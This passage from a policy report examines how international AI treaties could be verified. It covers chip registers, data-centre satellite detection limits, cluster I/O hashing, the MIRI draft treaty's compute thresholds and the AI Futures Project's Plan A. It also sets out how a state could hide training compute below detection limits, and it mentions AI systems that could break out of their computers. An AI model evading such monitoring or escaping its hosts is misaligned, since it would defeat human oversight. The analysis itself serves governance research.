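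States can cope when only one of these measures poses a problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments accept these inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses and the visits reveal little about the rest of their forces. Ships are used much more widely, and a visit to a shipyard could expose many secrets, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter. The great powers could therefore limit their warships in 1922 and 1930 and rely on their own intelligence services to check compliance.

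Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, in a "dead zone" for arms control. States have failed to agree limits on almost all of these technologies, including drones, cyber weapons and weapons in space, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same of military AI. An inspector would have to examine an AI system's inner workings to see what it is for, and the same algorithms may run through a country's weapons, intelligence work and commercial products.

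Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour, by watching what others do with a technology rather than who has it. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a cyberattack on a company, but it is a poor answer to loss of control, which may be impossible to reverse.

Their pessimism applies best to software. Daley places large computing clusters between missiles, which are easy to see, and biotechnology, which is not. A data centre with thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial site that needs power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military, so an inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Regulating compute instead of software makes an agreement easier to verify, but it doesn't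 remove the conflict between transparency and security.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better technology should help verification, since a satellite or a sensor can replace an inspector who might see things unrelated to the agreement. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better technology can also hinder it. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size.

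Suppose American data centres send monitors only a daily total of the chip-hours they used. A powerful AI system could compare those totals with satellite images, hiring and published research, and might work out how often a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable its chips are. The Chinese government could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better systems. American officials would have to assume the worst about what those systems could find.

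Daley describes a loop that follows from this fear:

1. The inspected state restricts the data it provides.
2. The other side is then less certain that the inspected state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lowers the minimum access the monitoring side needs. But it also lowers the maximum the other side will allow, because every piece of data reveals more. Agreement becomes easier if the minimum falls further than the maximum, and Daley offers no measurements that could settle whether it does for AI. His case rests on the history of arms control and on the logic of the loop.

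Daley's main proposed remedy is *filterability*. Monitoring channels should separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have found a way to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says that doing this for frontier computing against a hostile state remains conjecture. He also wants a trusted panel to test claims that an agreement is easy to evade, so that opponents can't raise a new technical doubt whenever a deal is close.

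Harack (2026) is more hopeful, and argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If such tools work well enough, the inspected state would have little reason to restrict its data, and the loop would not start.

### What inspectors can check in 2026

Negotiators first have to turn an aim into specific statements that inspectors can check, as a developer does in a safety case. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary approaches to verifying them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some methods are more mature than others, and Shih and colleagues call for more research and testing that involves officials and industry.

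Counting chips is the most mature method. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification, inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology if they were allowed into data centres. They would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras.

Some checks on chips don't require a site visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates checking a chip's location by signal delay as highly feasible and not invasive. It rates asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips as equally feasible but relatively invasive. Governments could try both methods under export controls before relying on them in an agreement.

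Confirming what the chips did is harder. Suppose a developer declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions, and a rival government suspects a secret training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. The devices compute a *hash* of whatever passes through, which is a short string that would change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal the data itself.

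The rival government can later pick some of these hashes and demand the data behind them. The developer sends it to a secure facility, where computers check that the data matches the hashes and that the work followed the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which both sides build and inspect this facility together, and only the verdict leaves it.

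The computers in the facility could be rigged. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring machines it trusts, and that the declared work be repeated on both sets and the results compared, so that neither government has to trust the other's chips.

These systems are not ready. In August 2026, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers had mostly agreed on what a minimal version should contain but were still finishing the technical papers. Amodo's pilot covers a single rack. In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months.

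Building the checks into the chips would take much longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For a meter that counts a chip's operations, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough chips have it, or five and a half to eight years in total.

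Simpler methods work as long as nobody tries to fool them. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers got this result with cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software is when an operator disguises the training. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they cover only the chips those companies rent out.

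Baker and colleagues find that methods based on people, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, need the least preparation. But nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Verifying the objects more relevant to risk tends to require judgement as well as measurement. Inspectors can check whether a developer protects its weights with the agreed locks and passwords, but a copy elsewhere leaves no trace for them to search for. They can use records to confirm many of the facts in a safety case, but experts may still disagree about whether those facts show that a model is safe.

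Capability tests have a similar problem. MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state to prove which model a developer submitted. It also warns that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. To monitor research, governments would depend largely on the methods Scher lists, such as interviews and code reviews.

### Where detection fails as data centres shrink

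Almost all of these methods apply to things a state has declared. Proving that nothing else exists is much harder, and the designers of technical systems usually leave that problem to others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* excludes undeclared compute from its scope. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls undeclared compute a very important problem but says its solutions are more political than technical.

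Large data centres are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that, at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, analysts can use commercial satellite images to identify the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee did not always match what the companies had announced, so they provide an independent check. But the images can't show the chips inside, and smaller data centres may sit in ordinary buildings.

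Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The difference is mostly due to cooling. A site with 10,000 chips usually has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, while smaller sites use equipment like that of many other commercial buildings.

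The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, at the same chip speed and 40% utilization as in the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What satellites can find if nobody hides the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
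| 10,000 | 10 MW | Near the limit of reliable detection | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

A site at the limit of reliable detection could therefore do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in a year, about 130 times what the cap allows. Even 100 chips could break the cap in less than ten months. If inspectors relied on satellites alone, they could enforce only a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which is over 20 times the compute that Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B.

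Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A large site stands out in a power company's records, though factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw power around the clock. A site with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as many ordinary businesses. Ansari adds that no published study shows how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

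These limits apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Spreading a large secret project over small sites creates a different weakness, because each additional site is another one that inspectors could find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates how many random inspections it would take to find at least one. If inspectors visit a random tenth of all possible locations, they have a 10% chance of finding a project with one site and an 88% chance of finding at least one site of a project with 20. Random inspections could therefore deter a project that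 needs a great deal of compute, but they offer much less protection if a single small site is enough to break the rule.

### Following the chips instead of looking for buildings

These limits explain why many authors would rather track chips than search for data centres. Smaller data centres are harder to recognise from the air, but their chips still come from the same few factories. Inspectors could register the chips there and follow them to monitored sites without having to spot the buildings. MIRI adds that many data centres don't train AI at all, so inspectors who searched for buildings would waste much of their time.

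Public data already link more AI chips to their owners than to their locations. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. From other records, it could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three parts: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Tracking new chips gets somewhat harder, since a violator needs to divert fewer chips, but it doesn't break down at any particular threshold. If tracking fails, governments can halt chip production. For chips at monitored sites,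 inspectors can cut the power as a last resort.

Tracking would also mean that the search for hidden chips is needed only at the start of the agreement, because no more could disappear afterwards. That search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that have no known company owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

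A chip may be missing even when its owner is known. Nvidia, for example, could not locate 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out ordinary graphics cards and legal or commercial obstacles, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their conclusion that tracking is technically sufficient therefore assumes a good deal of cooperation.

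### How much uncertainty each aim can tolerate

No agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. Harack and colleagues consider a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a rival's chips. They say that how worried a government should be in that case depends on the agreement's political purpose.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives a simple rule for how likely detection has to be. A rational government cheats only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. It will therefore comply if

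chance of being caught ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain equals the penalty, but inspectors need a 90% chance if the gain is nine times the penalty. Deterrence depends on how the potential cheat sees the gain and the penalty, and a government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage may consider the gain enormous.

In a capability race, small verification errors usually matter little. Suppose an agreement sets a chip quota and inspectors lose track of 1% of the world's chips, about 202,000. Even if one side had them all, its rival could still have most of the world's computing power. Each side mainly needs to learn of a large violation early enough to respond. Daley notes that monitors who detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model still provide information, but too late for it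 to serve as a warning.

Limits on proliferation can also work despite some leakage. If 20 non-parties shared those 202,000 chips equally, each would have about 10,000 and could train a respectable model in a year, but OpenAI was already using about 170 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The leakage would threaten the agreement more if a single non-party collected most of the chips.

Misuse leaves less room for error, since one stolen or published copy of a dangerous model can reach any number of attackers. But most governments gain nothing when a criminal group gets a powerful model, so they have less reason to cheat on rules meant to prevent it. Publication is also easy to see. Preventing the first theft or publication therefore matters more than verifying that every government complies.

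Loss of control is the hardest case because a single hidden run might be enough to cause it, and no later penalty would undo the harm. The 202,000 missing chips are a minor error under a quota, but together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four hours if each were as fast as an H100. A government that believes its own secret project is safe would also see a large gain from cheating and ignore the risk to everyone else.

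Inspectors could combine several methods to reduce the chance of missing such a run. If three independent methods each detect half of all violations, together they miss one in eight. However, the methods may not be independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. The real chance of missing a violation may therefore be higher.

Governments will decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and their past choices differ. Harack and colleagues recall that states spent decades solving the verification problem before agreeing to ban chemical weapons. They banned biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can also open the way to an agreement.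 States that expect deception then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China would probably want this kind of agreement.

For loss of control, the acceptable uncertainty also depends on how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. If a dangerous run takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the site is probably big enough for satellites to find. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years about 100 chips could train a model in a year that now takes 10,000 chips the same time. Satellites could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but not one with 100, so inspectors would have to know already where the chips were.

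## Why do treaty proposals regulate several objects at once?

Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips but probably not one with 100, so a treaty that limits training runs also needs rules about where chips go. Drafters who start by regulating one object keep running into problems like this. Most of the detailed proposals have ended up as *layered agreements*, which regulate several objects together.

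Drafters include some rules to make other rules enforceable. A register of chips doesn't slow anyone's training by itself, but inspectors can't check what a chip is being used for until they know where it is. MIRI's work on verification starts with locating the chips, then moves to confirming that they aren't being used for large-scale training.

Some rules close gaps that others leave. If a treaty caps new training runs but ignores existing models, a developer can keep improving an old one. A single rule can also both close a gap and help inspectors. A ban on designing more efficient AI chips stops developers from getting more computing out of their permitted sites. It also keeps secret data centres from becoming easier to hide, because more efficient chips need less electricity.

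### The MIRI draft, layer by layer

The fullest example is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join the agreement later. A technical body would run the monitoring and propose changes to the thresholds as AI develops. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. The draft is a single text of fifteen articles, but Scher and colleagues expect governments to split its contents across several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons.

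We can see what each layer contributes by asking how a developer could most easily build a more capable model if the parties dropped that layer.

The limits on training runs are the core of the draft. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Without the ban, chip owners could still use all their chips for the largest run they could manage, even if inspectors had counted every chip in the world.

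In the monitored band, inspectors allow only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test finished models in secret and use the results to revise the thresholds. Without this band, developers could train up to the limit with any method, and governments might learn that 10²⁴ FLOP had become enough for a dangerous model only after somebody had trained one.

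A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to the further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Many have public weights, which cannot be recalled. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Without the separate limit, a developer could download it and legally add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The limit cuts that addition to a tenth, though the model keeps the benefit of its earlier training. The parties would also have to add up successive rounds of training, since ten rounds at the limit come to 10²⁴ FLOP.

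These limits depend on the developer's honesty until inspectors can find the hardware. The draft therefore makes each party locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and update a register of its chips every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, because somebody could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

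Scher and colleagues argue that searching for old chips is worthwhile even if factories will soon have made far more new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Suppose 200,000 of the world's 20 million chips stay hidden. If the total later grows to 60 million, the hidden share falls from 1% to a third of 1%, but the 200,000 chips can still carry out the same forbidden run.

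Under the proposed timetable for the search, governments would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters would take about two years, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to consolidate everything.

Even with a register, inspection would be impractical if a country kept its chips in thousands of small rooms. The technical body could therefore require a party to move its chips to fewer sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Concentrated chips are also easier for other countries to disable if a party breaks the agreement.

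Inspectors at these sites would check what the chips compute. Without these checks, the parties might know that a country had a million chips but not whether it was using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The draft allows inspectors to use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work, among other methods. Operators might also have to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so chips with slow connections can serve users but are poorly suited to a large training run.

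If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off, so better monitoring would reduce how much useful computing the world gives up. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, makes the same point about treaties in general in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and better monitoring tools would let the owners switch them back on.

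The draft also covers chip factories. Inspectors would track chips from the production of processors and memory until they are installed in a declared facility, and any factory that can't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Without these rules, a country could hand over its old chips and fill a secret site with new ones. The draft sets no production quota, but the Executive Council could impose one to prevent a party from stockpiling chips before it withdraws.

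The research restrictions cover methods that would make all these limits too generous. The parties can lower the thresholds as methods gradually improve, but a sudden advance could come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a quite different approach to AI could succeed with very few chips, in which case rules on large clusters would hardly matter.

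Some of the research the draft restricts could let developers avoid the monitored facilities. This includes work on training methods that spread one run over many distant sites and on new ways to manufacture AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't make general-purpose systems more capable.

Export controls keep the forbidden work from moving to a country outside the agreement. The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, even between members. Any transfer of the equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Otherwise, a government could join the agreement, build a chip industry with the other members' help and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips inside a member state, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could ban this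 too.

Even with these layers, a government might refuse access or leave the treaty. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. To withdraw, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment. According to MIRI's summary, members could respond to evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with limited cyber or military attacks. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal would be hard to prevent. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

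Governments would also have to introduce the layers in a workable order. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first track chips at home and exchange limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them. Governments that aren't ready for a ban could still begin with the chip register, which would take the longest to build.

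### Why the limit is 16 chips

The size of cluster that people may keep outside monitored facilities has to match the limits on training. If the allowed size is too large, owners can break the training limits in private, and if it is too small, the authorities have to search for hardware that ordinary researchers own.

An H100 can do 989 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them at half their peak speed do

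16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years and 10²² FLOP in about two weeks.

The facility rule therefore protects the upper limit much better than the lower one. Few people would run a cluster for four years to train a model slightly over the upper limit, and their chips would be out of date before they finished. But anyone with 16 H100s could cross the lower threshold in two weeks without telling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They set the lower threshold high enough that a hobbyist wouldn't cross it by accident.

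Their own two figures, two years and about seven days, are half as long because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic, which is more relevant for a determined violator. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so nobody can stay under a limit by using less precise numbers. The table gives both sets of figures, with a cluster of 64 H100s for comparison.

| Cluster at half its peak speed | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²³ FLOP (limit for older models) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
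|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 7 days | 2.5 months | 2 years |
| 64 H100s, 16-bit | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 64 H100s, 8-bit | 2 days | 2.5 weeks | 6 months |

The middle column shows that somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster could download an open model and exceed the limit on further training within a few months. The rules on facilities and training work well together for new models, but less well for the old ones that the 10²³ limit is meant to cover.

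The draft also has to stop people from combining small clusters. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks if they lost no time sending data to one another. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a building, work together on a task or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes. The restriction on research into distributed training supports these rules, since better methods would make slow connections less of an obstacle.

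One critic argued that a limit of 16 chips is too low and that people could safely keep 64. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to match them. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed tenfold, 64 H100s would take about 50 years.

One of the draft's authors replied that the disagreement comes mainly from the training limit. The critic wanted to keep small clusters from matching the largest training runs so far. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less than those runs used. Someone with 64 H100s could exceed that limit in six months to a year. The author also preferred to base the calculation on 8-bit arithmetic.

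This answer holds as long as the parties want a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who thinks that limit is too cautious can consistently think the cluster limit is too cautious as well. But the critic's estimate of 50 years also assumes that algorithms improve only tenfold. If they improve threefold each year, they will reach a tenfold improvement in just over two years and a thousandfold improvement in a little over six. At that point, 64 H100s could match those largest runs in about six months. An agreement that allows larger clusters therefore also needs to limit research on algorithms effectively.

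Scher and colleagues say the parties might have to lower the limit from 16 H100 chips to eight if small clusters became more dangerous. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce, and they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would exempt nearly all private owners but could affect a university laboratory.

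### Plan A: public research and a controlled rise in capability

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, has similar layers to the MIRI draft but a different purpose. It would let companies continue towards superintelligence, slowly and in view of one another. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, stress that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

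Plan A's first layer is again chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, describes a system that tracks 98.5% of them with the help of audited data centres called "whitesites". Inspectors would need new technology that takes one or two years to develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan relies on tracking because neither country can break the deal if both know where all the chips are, so they don't have to trust each other.

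The plan's most unusual layer covers research, all of which companies would have to make public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the main way the parties would decide what to regulate. Roughly speaking, anyone could see the training code and designs that an AI researcher sees, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked what a company in another was doing, the two governments would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban.

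Suppose two companies have equal numbers of registered chips and one finds a training method that is ten times as efficient. An inspector who counts chips would not detect the change. Under Plan A, the company would have to publish the method, and its rivals could adopt it or ask for a ban. The publication rule also depends on the chip rule, because a company would need many chips to exploit a secret method on a large scale, and nearly all of them would be at sites with auditors.

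Two proposals can regulate the same object in opposite ways, as the MIRI draft and Plan A do with publication. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to publish or teach prohibited research, because it is meant to stop that research. Plan A is meant to have several companies advance together, so each company needs to know what the others have found.

The plan also regulates capability. According to the news summary, the parties would allow rapid progress in the early 2030s and then pause mid-decade, when AI systems matched human geniuses. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment before companies deployed millions of such systems. The parties couldn't determine when to pause from a chip register, so they would need public research and tests of the models.

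The last part of the plan is the threat that backs the deal, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's computing power, so neither could expect to win a sudden race with the chips it had accumulated. The MIRI draft doesn't require this, but Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let either government permanently shut down the other's clusters.

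Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than the MIRI draft. If inspectors tracked 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, they would miss about 300,000. A secret project using all of these could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within hours. Under Plan A, the monitored companies would together have about 66 times as much compute as the secret project and would keep improving their models. The project would have trouble overtaking them, although it could still build something dangerous.

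One reason to let the public frontier advance is that a secret project gains most when everyone else has stopped. But every advance also brings the permitted systems closer to being dangerous, so the plan's success depends on people using the extra years to make those systems safe.

### Whether to restrain compute, algorithms or both

The MIRI draft restrains both compute and algorithms. In Plan A, progress would come mainly from more compute, while the parties held algorithms back. A contributor to the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, who had worked on it for months, preferred the reverse, with governments heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve at whatever pace the remaining chips allowed. The contributor guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

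Based on the growth rates used earlier, completely stopping algorithmic progress would leave overall progress at roughly 56% of its former pace, while completely stopping the growth in compute would leave it at roughly 44%. The two choices differ less than the argument between their supporters suggests, and either one alone would let much of the progress continue.

Another participant in the same discussion thought Plan A did too little about research. Scientists have made much of their progress by sharing their findings, as Google's did when they published the transformer. If somebody discovered a far more efficient learning method and had to publish it, people could use it on modest hardware that no inspector would find. This critic would have American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories and make it a crime to spread advanced methods further.

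A reply in the discussion pointed out that, under that arrangement, the officials would tell both governments about the new method. Each could then run it on hidden chips, so the deal would be unstable even if the public knew nothing. Secrecy would still keep the method from terrorists and smaller states for a time, but it would not solve the problem between the two governments, which Plan A mainly addresses.

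How much this matters depends on whether anyone can find such a method. One defender of the plan attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to changes that depend on scale, which fits the evidence that the transformer helps large runs more than small ones. On that view, a small group would gain much less from a published method than a company with a monitored data centre would. The critic thinks a breakthrough that doesn't depend on scale is likely, and past trends can't rule that out.

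The plan's authors leave the question open. They include a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims to stop the development of more advanced AI for much longer, and one of them wrote that it might even be better than Plan A. They worry that limiting what researchers may tell one another would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's systems are safe.

### How the proposals compare

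*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It starts with what AI systems can do, and would ban those that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computers they run on. These bans target dangerous capabilities directly, but inspectors can't reliably test for them. The plan therefore adds licences and limits on training compute, which inspectors can measure.

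Aguirre's 2025 plan would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. It would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, so that developers can't get around the training limit with heavy inference. Licences built into the chips would enforce both limits. The plan would also regulate developers by making them legally liable for harm, with the strictest rules for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

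The table sets these plans beside two proposals from earlier sections.

| Proposal | Regulated objects | Thresholds | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty (2023) | Training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safety rules from 10²¹ | Preventing dangerous systems |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | Chips, developers | A certificate for each state instead of a number | Limiting proliferation |
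| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Capability, training runs, developers | Licences and limits based on training compute | Preventing loss of control |
| Aguirre's plan (2025) | Training runs, inference, chips, developers | 10²⁷ FLOP for training; 10²⁰ operations per second for running | Preventing loss of control |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025) | Training runs, chips, facilities, research | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | Preventing loss of control |
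| AI Futures Project's Plan A (2026) | Chips, facilities, research, capability | 98.5% of chips tracked; a pause at the level of human geniuses | Slowing the race to prevent loss of control |

The thresholds depend on what each author fears. Scher and colleagues think a single mistake could be fatal, so they set their limit below the level of models people already use. Aguirre's limit leaves room for powerful systems with a narrower purpose. Belfield's proposal doesn't need a global cap because it is mainly about who gets the technology.

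Only some of these layers help inspectors work out where to look. To check which ones do, it is useful to divide enforcement into three tasks, as Koopmanschap and Barten do: policing chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. The MIRI draft has rules for all three. Belfield's registry begins at the factory, so it mainly covers new chips. Aguirre's licences would work on chips designed for them, but governments would have to find older chips before modifying or retiring them.

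Scher and colleagues observe the same weakness in other plans. Some leave out the search for existing chips, while others seem to rely on it implicitly, for instance when they depend on engineers fitting old chips with monitoring devices.

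## What does regulating several objects cost?

Every layer that closes a gap also gives governments more to define, inspect and argue about. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on at least eight definitions that could become outdated, including three limits on training, three measures of what counts as a small cluster, a list of approved training methods and a description of the restricted research.

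Many of these definitions depend on one another. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the main training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parties cut that limit to a third to keep up with one year of algorithmic progress, the same chips would reach it in about eight months. To restore the original two years, the parties would have to reduce the permitted cluster to about five chips, and people who had obeyed the old rule would have to give up some of their chips.

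Scher and colleagues would let their technical body change such details quickly, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. Amending the treaty's purposes would require a slower procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction. Each additional definition still gives the two governments another chance to disagree.

More layers also affect more people. Scher and colleagues list eleven methods for finding AI chips, which each country would use at home while others checked its work. Sales records, satellites and inspections work well for the largest sites. For clusters of 16 chips, they rate mandatory reporting, offers to buy or store chips, black market monitoring, and sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers as very useful domestically. A chip register can therefore require auditors or undercover police, depending on where the parties set the threshold.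 Restrictions on research would also affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it.

Additional checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose 500 data centres all obey the rules, and each check wrongly flags 5% of them every year. One check would flag 25 sites a year, while four independent checks would flag about 93. After dozens of false alarms, governments might stop cooperating, or inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in steps, from asking for an explanation to temporarily shutting down a cluster or imposing partial penalties.

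### When another layer helps

Suppose an agreement to prevent loss of control needs a training limit, a chip register, checks on what the chips do and restrictions on research. All four layers have to hold, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If these chances are independent, the whole agreement holds with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

To raise the total to 90%, the parties would have to make each layer about 97% reliable. Leaving one layer out of the treaty wouldn't improve the odds, because the aim would still depend on it.

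The arithmetic is much kinder when several layers can catch the same violation. If a forbidden training run has to get past four independent checks, and each catches half of all violations, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94.

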